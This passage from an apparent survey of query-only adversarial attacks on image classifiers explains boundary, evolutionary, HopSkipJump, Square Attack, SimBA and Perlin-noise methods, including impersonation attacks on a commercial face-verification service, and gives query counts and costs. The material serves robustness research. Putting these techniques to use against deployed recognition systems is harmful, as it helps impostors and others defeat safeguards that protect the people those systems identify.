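The final perturbations were about as small as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, their mean squared size was half that of Carlini and Wagner's and a third larger than that of DeepFool, another gradient-based method. But the boundary attack used 1.2 million queries per image on average, while DeepFool ran the network forwards 7 times and backwards 37 times. Most of the boundary attack's queries made only small further reductions in the perturbation. One targeted example started from an image of a Dalmatian.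 After about 10,000 queries, the image looked like an ordinary tiger cat, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

Because the boundary attack uses no gradients or scores, hiding them doesn't stop it. Brendel and colleagues tried it on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that makes the gradients vanish. A simple gradient attack failed completely, but the boundary attack succeeded, with perturbations slightly larger than usual on MNIST and about twice as large (in mean squared size) on CIFAR-10.

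They also tested two Clarifai services, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities, using only the top name each returned. Some perturbations were as small as those on ImageNet networks. Most were at least 10,000 times larger in mean squared size, enough to leave slightly visible noise in some pictures.

### Evolving faces

The step towards the original is essential. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, a different team from the one behind the 2026 survey, proved that purely random steps almost never bring the image closer. If D is the current distance to the original, n the number of pixel values and σ the strength of the noise (the same for every value), the chance that a random step shortens the distance is at most

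4D² / (σ²n²)

In a space with many dimensions, a random step is almost perpendicular to the direction of the original image, and a perpendicular step always increases the distance to it. The face images have 37,632 values, and the random change to each value has a standard deviation σ equal to 1% of the current distance D. With these settings, the chance that a step reduces the distance is at most about 1 in 35,000. This bound is far above the true chance because the proof uses a very loose inequality.

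Dong and colleagues' attack is a (1+1) version of CMA-ES. It adds a pull towards the original to every random step, and strengthens the pull when more than one step in five succeeds. Full CMA-ES records how every pair of values varies together, which is impractical for thousands of values, so they kept only one variance per value. When a step succeeds, the values that moved most get a larger variance. Each new step changes a twentieth of the values, favouring those with large variances. The search runs on a coarser 45-by-45 grid, which the attacker enlarges to fit the face.

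They attacked three face-recognition networks with photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection. A dodging attack makes the network treat two pictures of one person as different people, and an impersonation attack makes it treat pictures of two people as the same person. The table gives the average squared change per pixel value, in millionths, for impersonation attacks on a network called CosFace, with 500 pairs of faces. The optimisation attack measures the distance to the boundary in a given direction by repeatedly halving the search interval. "NES with labels" is Ilyas and colleagues' noise method.

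| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 11,000 | 2,900 | 280 | 7.4 |
| Optimisation attack | 7,700 | 1,900 | 710 | 28 |
| NES with labels | 93,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 | 3,100 |
| Evolutionary attack | 650 | 37 | 15 | 5.3 |

At 5,000 queries, the evolutionary attack's perturbations were about 50 times smaller than those of the next-best attack. A squared change of 37 millionths is about 1.5 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. By 100,000 queries, the boundary attack had nearly caught up, so the evolutionary attack's main advantage is reaching a small perturbation with fewer queries. On CosFace, the evolutionary attack's perturbations at 100,000 queries were also smaller than those of a standard white-box attack (5.3 millionths against 8.0).

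The learned variances, which give CMA-ES its name, contributed little by themselves. Dong and colleagues compared results at 10,000 queries with parts of the method switched off. For impersonation on CosFace, learning the variances reduced the distortion from 92 to 85 millionths, and using them to choose which values to change reduced it to 64. The coarser grid brought it down to 15.

They also tested the attacks on a live face-verification service on Tencent's AI platform. The service returned a similarity score, which they reduced to a yes or no by counting anything above 90 as a match. They ran impersonation attacks on 10 pairs of faces, with up to 10,000 queries each. The evolutionary attack again had the lowest average distortion, at 2,540 millionths, compared with 16,300 for the boundary attack and 17,100 for the optimisation attack. NES with labels failed altogether. However, the evolutionary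 attack's distortion was about 170 times larger than on CosFace with the same number of queries, and ten pairs are too few for a reliable ranking.

These impersonation attacks start from the exact photograph that the system has on file, which a real impostor might not have. Dong and colleagues repeated the laboratory experiment starting from a different picture of the same person, and the results hardly changed.

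### A gradient from yes and no

The boundary attack and its evolutionary successor both discard failed steps. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses them, because a failed step at the decision boundary shows which direction to avoid and is as informative as a successful one.

HopSkipJump starts from a misclassified image and repeats three operations. First, it finds the boundary on the line between that image and the original by repeated halving. Then it submits many copies of the boundary image with small random perturbations, weights each perturbation +1 if the copy is misclassified and −1 if it isn't, and averages them. Finally, it steps away from the boundary in the direction of that average, halving the step until the new image is misclassified. The next halving search ends closer to the original.

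The middle operation is the NES formula with each score replaced by +1 or −1. On the four-pixel classifier, the three directions tried earlier had slopes of 5, 5 and −1. At the boundary, labels would show only the signs of these slopes. Adding the first two directions and subtracting the third gives 1, −3, 1, −1, which has the right sign for all four pixels.

If the boundary is nearly flat, an attacker who sees only labels needs only about 1.6 times as many random directions as with exact slopes to get an equally good estimate. Each direction also takes one query, while paired scores take two. But this works only very close to the boundary, because elsewhere every copy gets the same label. For a 224-by-224 colour image, each search for the boundary takes about 26 queries, and the perturbations have to be tiny.

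Chen and colleagues compared it with earlier label-only attacks on ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet photographs. These are median Euclidean distances from the original:

| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | Untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Optimisation attack | Untargeted | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
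| Boundary attack | Targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Optimisation attack | Targeted | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A distance of 2.30, if spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about 1.5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. HopSkipJump needed about a quarter as many queries as the boundary attack to reach that distance. Targeted attacks remained much harder, and Chen and colleagues suspect that an unlucky starting photograph can trap the search.

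Even a successful attacker learns the gradient only roughly. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so 20,000 answers could not determine even the sign of the gradient for each of the image's 150,528 values.

Other attacks avoid estimating a gradient. *ADBA* (2024) compares random directions two at a time, testing both at the same distance from the original image, and keeps the one that produces a wrong label. This takes fewer queries than measuring the distance to the boundary in each direction. *ADBA* beat four other label-only attacks on six ImageNet networks.

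### Whole populations

Tajima and Ono (2024), in *EvolBA*, combined CMA-ES with the movements of HopSkipJump. Each generation has 117 candidates around an image near the boundary. The search moves towards the misclassified candidates and away from the correctly classified ones, weighting each by its rank. A binary search then brings the image back towards the original. Like the face attack, EvolBA keeps one variance per pixel value, but it searches all 150,528 values directly.

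They compared it with HopSkipJump and the boundary attack on 50 images. The average distances after 30,000 queries were:

| Network | EvolBA | HopSkipJump | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 3.09 | 3.28 | 3.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.52 | 3.07 | 4.28 |
| Inception v3 | 1.85 | 31.48 | 2.05 |
| Vision transformer | 3.08 | 3.37 | 3.65 |

EvolBA and HopSkipJump were close on every network except Inception v3, and HopSkipJump was ahead on the other three at 10,000 queries. HopSkipJump's figure of 31.48 on Inception v3 is strange, since even the old boundary attack did well on that network. HopSkipJump may have got stuck in local optima, which is Tajima and Ono's general criticism of it, but a problem with the set-up could produce the same number.

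EvolBA can also start from a blend of the photograph's coarse shapes and the fine detail of a fractal pattern, instead of from random noise. At 2,000 queries, this reduced the average distance on VGG19 from 20.30 to about 16, roughly the same as HopSkipJump's. By 30,000 queries, the choice of starting point made almost no difference.

Checking every member of a population takes many queries. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, a 2026 workshop paper by Duwe, Münz and Hoos, describes DACES, an attack that uses fewer queries by checking only some members. DACES is a CMA-ES with 23 candidates. It starts at the original photograph and widens the random noise until a candidate is misclassified. From then on, a candidate's fitness is its distance from the original, plus a huge penalty if the model labels it correctly.

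Only checking a candidate's label requires a query; computing its distance from the original does not. While the population is far from the boundary, DACES checks only the candidate closest to the original and, if it is misclassified, treats the rest as misclassified too. Once that candidate is classified correctly, DACES checks about the best 30%, and if most of those are also classified correctly, it checks all of them. This makes the same query budget last for 80% more generations.

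Duwe and colleagues ran five attacks on seven ImageNet networks, with 200 images per network and 30,000 queries per image. They added up the size of the perturbation over the whole search, so an attack that shrinks the perturbation early gets a lower total. DACES had the lowest average, about 146,000 compared with 186,000 for HopSkipJump. It was also the fastest of the attacks that ran on graphics processors, at 25 seconds per image. The (1+1) attack from the face experiments took 300 seconds because it can test only one candidate at a time.

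The ranking depended heavily on the network. CGBA, an attack that searches along a curved path near the boundary, came last on average, but it beat DACES on VGG-16, and its total on a vision transformer was less than half of DACES's. On the small images of CIFAR-100, DACES came third on average, and HopSkipJump's total on ResNet-50 was about a quarter of DACES's. An auditor would do better to run several of these attacks and keep the smallest perturbation for each image. Duwe and colleagues calculated that using all five attacks this way on ImageNet gives an average distance of 1.44, and that leaving out DACES raises the average to 2.26.

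### What each kind of answer costs

Ilyas and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, holding the network, the limit and the goal fixed. Compared with having every score, having only the top score multiplied the number of queries by about 4, and having only the label multiplied it by more than 200. The second increase reflects their label-only method as much as the lack of scores, since later label-only methods use far fewer queries. The table gives the approximate number of queries needed to succeed on half of the images, under limits on the largest change to any pixel. The NES figures are for Inception v3 and the others are for ResNet-50.

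| What the model returns | Targeted, limit 0.05 | Untargeted, limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 11,550 (NES) | Under 10,000 (CMA-ES) |
| Top label and its score | 49,624 (NES) | No comparable figure |
| Top label only | 2.7 million (NES with labels); over 20,000 (HopSkipJump) | 5,000 to 20,000 (HopSkipJump) |

The difference can disappear at looser limits. In Qiu and colleagues' test, random patterns fooled the classifier on half of the images within about 20 queries. This approach needs no scores, because an attacker who sees only labels can submit the patterns and notice when the label changes. HopSkipJump would be a poor choice here, because it starts with a large perturbation and uses its queries to shrink it. Its median perturbation was still 0.057 after 1,000 queries.

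Ilyas and colleagues quote a Clarifai price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median attack with full scores would cost about $22. Without scores, their method would cost about $6,500, and 20,000 queries of HopSkipJump would cost $42.

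## How a smaller search space saves queries

In the face-recognition attacks, searching a coarser grid reduced the distortion more than learning which pixel values to change did. Similarly, in other query-only attacks, the attacker's choice of what to vary often matters more than how the algorithm picks the next candidate.

Changing one of the 268,203 pixel values in an image for Inception v3 usually has almost no effect on the score, and changing them all at random gives only a very rough estimate of the gradient. If the attacker can describe a perturbation with 7,500 numbers instead, an equally accurate estimate of the best direction takes about 36 times fewer queries. This only helps if the 7,500 numbers can still describe a perturbation that works.

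### Tiles

Tiling divides the image into equal squares and changes every pixel in a square by the same amount. It relies on neighbouring pixels having similar effects on the score.

Suppose the four-pixel classifier had weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1. Lowering all four pixels by 0.1 would reduce the lead by 0.7, so an attacker who treated them as a single tile would need at most two queries to find an error. With the real weights of 3, −2, 1 and −1, the changes mostly cancel, so lowering all four by 0.1 only reduces the lead from 0.4 to 0.3, and raising them increases it. A one-tile search would never find an error, although there are several within the limit.

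Real networks are closer to the first case. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) tested a single random pattern per image, in which each tile went up or down by the full limit with equal probability. At a limit of 0.05, one such pattern often fooled any of three ImageNet networks. The most effective number of tiles was the same for all three networks and every limit tested.

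They then searched for better patterns with several evolution strategies. The table gives results for Inception v3 with 50 tiles (presumably along each side, since 50 equal squares can't fill a square image). The budget was 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

| Algorithm | Untargeted: average queries | Untargeted: success | Targeted: average queries | Targeted: success |
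|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1) with occasional large jumps | 510 | 97.3% | 9,789 | 83.2% |
| CMA-ES, one variance per value | 623 | 98.7% | 6,768 | 94.0% |
| Full CMA-ES | 630 | 99.2% | 6,662 | 100% |
| CMA-ES, one variance per value, extremes only | 485 | 97.4% | 8,957 | 64.2% |

For untargeted attacks, the choice of algorithm made little difference, but changing the fitness function made more. When Meunier and colleagues replaced the logarithm of the correct class's probability with its margin over the other classes, the (1+1) strategy's average fell from 510 queries to 347. Targeted attacks are harder, and full CMA-ES was clearly more reliable for them than the (1+1) strategy.

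The last row shows a further reduction, in which each tile can only go up or down by the full limit. Successful perturbations usually lie at these extremes. The restriction lowered the median number of queries for untargeted attacks from 191 to 38, but also lowered the success rate for targeted attacks from 94.0% to 64.2%. Meunier and colleagues attribute the failures on hard images to the restricted search space. However, an older attack that also uses only the extremes, but can split its tiles into smaller ones, succeeded on every targeted image in the same test. The failures may therefore come from combining large tiles with extreme values, or from the way the evolution strategy searched them.

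### Low frequencies

An attacker can also make neighbouring pixels change together by building the perturbation from waves. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of brightness to very fine stripes, and the attacker can then search only the broad patterns.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* tests this with SimBA, which works through a list of directions in random order and uses each one at most once. In the basic version, a direction is one colour channel of one pixel. In the low-frequency version, it is a wave from the lowest eighth of the frequencies, and SimBA adds higher frequencies if those run out. Because the directions are all perpendicular, the length of the perturbation is the step size times the square root of the number of steps kept. With a step size of 0.2, a hundred kept steps produce a perturbation of length 2.

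On a ResNet-50, 98% of the low-frequency waves lowered the correct class's score when the attacker either added or subtracted them, compared with 73% of the single-pixel changes. The waves also lowered it more steeply. Using them reduced the median number of queries for an untargeted attack from 944 to 582 and made the average perturbation about a quarter smaller.

Attacks on some images need fine detail, though. In targeted attacks, the low-frequency version had a lower median than the pixel version (4,854 queries against 7,038), but it hadn't succeeded on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them. On CIFAR-10, the low-frequency version averaged more queries than the pixel version (353 against 322). CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so they have far fewer values and there is less to gain from leaving some out.

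### Random squares

Tiles have fixed positions. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, let the squares land anywhere and change size during the search. Their attack for a limit on the largest change to any pixel works like this:

1. The attacker covers the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each colour in a stripe goes up or down by the full limit at random.
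2. The attacker picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, sets the whole square to the original values plus the limit or minus the limit.
3. The attacker submits the image and keeps the square if the correct class's lead has fallen.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the budget runs out.

On a 224-by-224 image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide. They shrink on a fixed schedule to 3 pixels in the last fifth of a 10,000-query budget. A new square can overwrite an old one, so the search can correct earlier choices, unlike SimBA, which never returns to a direction it has used.

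Andriushchenko and colleagues then changed parts of the method one at a time and tested each version on ResNet-50 with 1,000 images and a limit of 0.05. Every version started from stripes and succeeded on every image.

| What changes in one step | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, each value up or down independently | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels, each colour moving the same way throughout | 339 | 53 |
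| A square, each value up or down independently | 153 | 15 |
| A rectangle, each colour moving the same way throughout | 93 | 16 |
| A square, each colour moving the same way throughout | 73 | 11 |

The rule for keeping or rejecting a change is the same in every row, so the more than fivefold saving in queries comes entirely from what the attacker changes. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the median from 11 queries to 26.

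Square Attack keeps one candidate and uses no crossover or learned distribution, yet it used fewer queries than the tiled evolution strategies. On the same network and at the same limit, full CMA-ES with tiles needed an average of 270 queries and a median of 143. Square Attack has since become part of a standard robustness test.

Averages like these can be misleading when attacks succeed on different images. In another experiment, which limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, Square Attack averaged 616 queries on ResNet-50 and low-frequency SimBA averaged 582. But Square Attack failed on only 0.7% of images and SimBA failed on 12.7%, so Square Attack's average included hard images that SimBA's left out. On the images where these two attacks and a third all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 287 queries and SimBA averaged 563.

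### Four numbers

In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) reduced the search much further. They used procedural noise, which film and video producers use to generate textures, such as natural surfaces, from formulas. Their version of one kind, Perlin noise, needs only four numbers: a horizontal wavelength, a vertical wavelength, the number of layers of detail, and the frequency of the bands in the pattern.

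The attack on Inception v3 could change each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Choosing the four numbers at random succeeded on 91.6% of images and took about 36 queries on average. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and uses it to choose the next query, reached the same success rate with an average of 7 queries. Bayesian optimisation is impractical for hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so a smaller search space saves queries in two ways: it leaves less to search, and it allows the attacker to use a better algorithm.

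A more sophisticated algorithm isn't always better, even when there are only four numbers to search over. Co and colleagues also tried L-BFGS, a standard method that follows estimated slopes. With up to 1,000 queries per image, it succeeded on 86.5% of images, a lower success rate than random choice, because it kept getting stuck at poor local optima.

The drawback is that four numbers can't describe most perturbations. Raising the limit for Bayesian optimisation from 100 queries to 1,000 only improved its success rate from 91.6% to 92.8%. An attack called Bandits, which estimates gradients in a much larger space, succeeded on 36.7% of images with 100 queries, but on 96.9% with 10,000.

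Perlin noise also works on photographs the attacker has never tested it on. Co and colleagues generated 1,000 random patterns and added each to the same 5,000 images. Inception v3 misclassified 57.7% of the images with the median pattern, compared with 27.0% with random pixel noise at the same limit and 22.3% with no noise. One pattern caused errors on 86.7% of images for VGG-19, 77.4% for ResNet-50 and 73.2% for Inception v3.

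An attacker who starts with stripes, squares or Perlin noise is therefore using general knowledge about image networks, which researchers gained by attacking other networks. The attacker does not need to know which features inside this particular network the pattern disturbs.

### Shapes and generated pictures

*Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) builds perturbations out of overlapping transparent shapes. A circle takes seven numbers, which give its position, radius, colour and transparency. A hundred circles therefore take 700 numbers, compared with 3,072 for all the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. The algorithm starts with one set of shapes, alters one shape at random, and keeps the better of the old and new sets.

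In targeted attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks, the goal was to get each of 100 images classified as each of the nine wrong classes, with a limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. With 100 circles, between 94.3% and 99.0% of attacks succeeded, after about 900 to 1,100 queries on average. Shrinking the search space to five circles (35 numbers) lowered the success rate to between 54% and 59%, and the successful attacks took more queries.

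The comparison with older attacks also suggests that success depends on more than the number of unknowns. Williams and Li ran GenAttack and NES on an 8-by-8 colour grid, which has only 192 numbers, and both succeeded less often than even the worst version of Art-Attack. They suspect that noise is more effective when concentrated in small patches, because their circles had a maximum radius of about five pixels. Their triangles and rectangles had no such limit and, at their best settings, did worse than circles. The shape and the permitted size both changed, so this isn't a clean test of the idea.

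An attacker can also search over whole pictures instead of perturbations. The generator in a generative adversarial network turns a short list of random numbers, a point in its latent space, into a realistic picture. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, set the class of picture to generate and evolved the list until the classifier assigned the picture to a different class. The list had 100 numbers for handwritten digits and 80 for CIFAR-10.

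Their best fitness function rewarded pictures for which the classifier gave similar probabilities to its top two classes and a low probability to the intended one. They report success rates of up to 35% on digits and 75% on CIFAR-10. These are shares of all the pictures the search generated, so they aren't comparable with the other success rates here, which are shares of given images that the attacker got misclassified. If a search finds one weak spot and generates thousands of similar pictures around it, each one counts as a success.

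The approach also doesn't start from an original photograph, so it has no perturbation limit. The correct label is the class the generator was supposed to draw, so a badly drawn airplane could count as an attack. Nesmachnow and Toutouh say people could correctly identify all the pictures, but give no details of how they checked this, despite generating about four million for CIFAR-10 alone. An attacker also needs a generator trained on suitable data, which most query-only attacks don't require.

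### How much does evolution add?

The simplest comparison is with a search that never builds on its earlier results. *EvoBA* (Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu, 2021) tests a very simple evolution strategy against a purely random attack of this kind. In each generation, the strategy picks one pixel of the current image and creates 30 children, each with a different random colour at that pixel. The child with the lowest score for the correct class becomes the next parent, even if its own parent scored lower. The random attack starts again from the original photograph for every query and changes many pixels at once.

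On CIFAR-10, with up to 2,000 queries, EvoBA succeeded on every image and the random attack on 69.5%. EvoBA changed about 6 pixels per image, compared with about 32 for the random attack. With a limit below 112 queries, however, the random attack succeeded more often. A few drastic random changes are enough to get many images misclassified, and selection helps only on the rest.

EvoBA's lead over SimBA was smaller. On CIFAR-10, both attacks succeeded on every image, and EvoBA averaged 179 queries to SimBA's 207, although Ilie and colleagues ran SimBA on only 50 images. On handwritten digits, EvoBA succeeded on every image, while SimBA succeeded on 56%, less than the random attack's 60.5%. SimBA probably did worse because it could change each pixel only once and by only 0.2, while the other two attacks could set a pixel to any value. If so, the changes an attack was allowed to make mattered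 more than whether it learned from its earlier queries.

To test whether a population helps, Nesmachnow and Toutouh compared their evolutionary algorithm with a local search that alters one candidate at a time and restarts when it stops improving. Both used the same generator, fitness function and number of evaluations. The evolutionary algorithm produced 28% more misclassified digits and 36% more misclassified CIFAR-10 pictures. The choice of fitness function had an effect of about the same size. Their best function increased the evolutionary algorithm's total by 46% on digits and 29% on CIFAR-10, compared with a simpler one that only rewarded low confidence.

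These experiments strongly support selection, because an attacker who keeps useful changes finds adversarial images that independent guesses miss. The evidence for populations and learned distributions is weaker and depends on the task. Square Attack, which uses neither, beat tiled CMA-ES in untargeted attacks. But in Meunier and colleagues' targeted attacks, full CMA-ES succeeded on every image, while the (1+1) strategy failed on one in six.

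### Learning from earlier attacks

The searches above start afresh with each image, so what an attacker learns about the target from one image is lost before the next, unless a researcher notices it and builds it into the method. Reinforcement learning can carry some of that knowledge over to new images. The attacker trains a policy, a program that chooses the next action from what it has observed so far, by rewarding it over many practice attacks for actions that lead towards an error.

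*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) describes policies that adapt two existing black-box attacks, including HopSkipJump, as they run. The experiments cover MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the final test uses 100 attacks not used in training, with randomly chosen starting and original images. Some earlier policies needed the model's confidence values, but *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) extends the approach to attackers who see only labels.

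Training a policy uses queries too, so they should be included when counting the queries it saves. If a policy needs a million queries to train and then saves 1,000 on each attack, it takes 1,000 attacks to make up for the training queries. An attacker who wants a single misclassified image would do better with Square Attack. An attacker who can train on a private copy of a similar model avoids querying the target during training, but the policy then has to transfer to the target.

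Researchers have started to automate the design of the attack itself. *Claudini* (2026) describes a research pipeline that automatically develops new attacks on language models from more than 30 published ones, although the new attacks need white-box access.

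## Why search succeeds without understanding

Selection needs no theory of the model because it only has to rank candidates. The search so often finds, within so few queries, an input the classifier gets wrong because the effects of many small changes add up in the classifier's score, and because such inputs lie very close to ordinary photographs.

### A ranking is enough

The attacker on the four-pixel classifier decided whether to keep each change by comparing two leads. If the classifier had returned the cube of the lead instead, the attacker would have kept the same changes and found the same image, because a smaller lead always has a smaller cube. Knowing why one candidate beat another wouldn't change which one survives, though it could help the attacker propose better candidates.

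Evolutionary search can make progress against an image classifier because nearly every change to the image moves the scores a little. It wouldn't open a combination lock, which responds the same way to every wrong code. This doesn't yet explain how such small movements can add up to an error within the perturbation limit.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the standard explanation. Take a score that is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and let the attacker change each value by at most ε. The most damaging perturbation moves every value by ε in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. It shifts the score by

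ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the attacker chooses each direction by tossing a coin, helpful and harmful changes mostly cancel. The typical shift (its standard deviation) is then only

ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

When all the weights have the same size, the worst shift is √n times the typical random one, or about 388 times for a colour photograph with 150,528 values. If the weights follow a bell curve instead, the ratio is still about 310. It is small only when a few pixels carry nearly all the weight or when the image has few pixels. For the four-pixel classifier, it is 1.8.

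The limit applies to each value separately, so it stays the same as the image grows, while the sum gains more terms. A pattern too faint to see can therefore outweigh the picture's visible content if it lines up with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues call this effect "accidental steganography".

A query-only attacker has to find the harmful directions by testing. Testing every value separately would take 150,528 queries, so testing blocks of values is a compromise. Suppose the weights are equal in size but the attacker doesn't know their signs. The attacker first moves every value up or down by ε at random, then reverses the changes one block at a time, keeping each reversal that lowers the lead. This takes one query for the starting pattern and one for each block.

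Inside a block, the changes still mostly cancel, but the attacker can make sure the remainder does harm. With k blocks, the total shift is about 0.8 × √k times that of a typical random pattern.

| Blocks tested | Shift, compared with a typical random pattern | Share of the worst possible shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 times | 2% |
| 1,000 | 25 times | 7% |
| 10,000 | 80 times | 21% |
| 150,528 (one value each) | 388 times | 100% |

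The shift grows with the square root of the number of queries, so early queries add more to it than later ones. On real networks, moving all the pixels in a tile or square together works even better.

### Do networks behave like weighted sums?

A neural network may behave like a weighted sum when the changes to its input are small. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues tested a consequence of this in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023). In a weighted sum, an attacker who can alter only a random half of the values can shift the score by half as much on average, and doubling the limit on how much each value can change makes up the difference. The success rate should therefore depend on that limit multiplied by the share of values the attacker can alter.

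Researchers ran gradient attacks on a ResNet-50 with 10,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing each attack to change only a randomly chosen share of the values. When they plotted success against that share multiplied by the limit on how much each value could change, the curves for different shares almost coincided. An attacker who controls a tenth of the values with a limit of 0.05 does about as well as one who controls all of them with a limit of 0.005. If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the whole change, the weighted sum predicts that success depends on the limit multiplied by the square root of the share, and the networks' behavior matched that prediction too. The two correct predictions are good evidence for the linear account.

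*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reaches the opposite conclusion. Many networks are exact weighted sums inside small regions of image space, with different weights in each region. The paper reports that a photograph and its adversarial version usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the linear account, in which one set of weights applies along the whole path. But the number of regions doesn't show how much the weights change from one to the next. If the weights change only slightly, the effects of small changes to the image still add up, and the results of Godfrey and colleagues suggest that they do.

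An adversarial input has to fool the model without changing the correct answer, so a large number of pixels isn't enough. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, analyzes the case where the model and the correct rule are both weighted sums. Adversarial inputs exist if the image is closer to the model's boundary than to the correct one. They can also exist when the image isn't closer to the model's boundary, if the two boundaries meet at a wide angle, because the attacker can then cross the model's boundary without reaching the correct one. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) bases a rival to the linear explanation on this kind of tilt, though it describes the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time.

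### How close is the nearest error?

Suppose the decision boundary near a photograph is flat, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it has length r. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to that shortest path. Only about 1/√d of a random step's length is towards the boundary, so random noise needs a length of about r√d to cause an error.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this and extended it to an attacker who can search only some of the directions. The best perturbation among all combinations of m random directions has a length of about √(d/m) × r. With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only 10 times as long as the shortest one, compared with 388 times for pure noise on an ImageNet photograph. The same square root governs the block search. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of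 classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, derived the √d rule for further kinds of noise and confirmed it on deep networks.

Perturbation directions can fool a network even if they mean very little. Fawzi and colleagues showed this with a perturbation built entirely from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", repeated at different sizes, positions and strengths. It was too faint to see, but the network labelled the resulting picture "pineapple".

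Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned the argument round and used errors in noise to work out how close the nearest error is. Add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and suppose the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are, and a bell curve exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. The boundary must therefore be 2.33σ away. In general,

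distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (−2.33 for 1%).

With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the photograph. The noise has a length of about 0.1 × 388, or 39, so a typical noisy copy is about 170 times farther away than the nearest error. A perturbation of length 0.23, spread evenly over the photograph, would change each value by about a sixth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

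Making the network more accurate in noise helps surprisingly little. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only increases the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.48.

Random sampling misses even a flat boundary, which has none of the pockets that Szegedy and colleagues described. Although a random perturbation of length 0.46 is twice as long as the distance to the boundary, it has practically no chance of crossing, because at least half of its length would have to lie along one particular direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions. But half of all random perturbations bring the image slightly closer to the boundary, so a search that keeps those makes steady progress.

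Combining the block search with the flat boundary gives a rough estimate of how many queries an untargeted attack needs:

queries ≈ 1.6 × (distance to the nearest error / limit per pixel)²

The number of pixels cancels out because a larger image has more directions to search but also more values the attacker can change. With the nearest error at a distance of 0.23, the estimate is about 34 queries for a limit of 0.05 and 850 for a limit of 0.01. In the tests by Qiu and colleagues on ResNet-50, the median attack took about 20 queries at a limit of 0.05. The estimate is at least of the right order of magnitude, although 0.23 is an example, not a distance measured on that network.

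### Is the boundary really flat?

These calculations fail if the boundary bends sharply. Fawzi and colleagues proved that their rule still holds for gently curved boundaries, with slightly looser constants. If the attacker searches 1% of the dimensions, the boundary must curve no more than a sphere whose radius is about 500 times the distance to the nearest error.

They couldn't measure this curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they tested the prediction instead. On four networks, with 1,000 images each, they compared the shortest perturbation in a random set of directions with the predicted length. The average ratio of the two lengths was between 1.00 and 1.10, even when they searched only a hundredth of the dimensions. Two-dimensional slices through the boundary also looked almost flat, except at junctions where the regions of different classes meet.

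Ford and colleagues made a similar check on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient attack could find. For most images, the relationship between the two was close to what a flat boundary predicts.

The estimate can be further off for individual images. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies were labelled "miniature poodle", which puts the poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246 if it is flat. An attack found an image with that label at 0.189. But another attack produced the label "indri" at a distance of only 0.024. If that boundary were also flat, 38% of the noisy copies should have been labelled "indri". Ford and colleagues don't report the actual share, so it is unclear whether the boundary bends there.

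### The shape of the adversarial region

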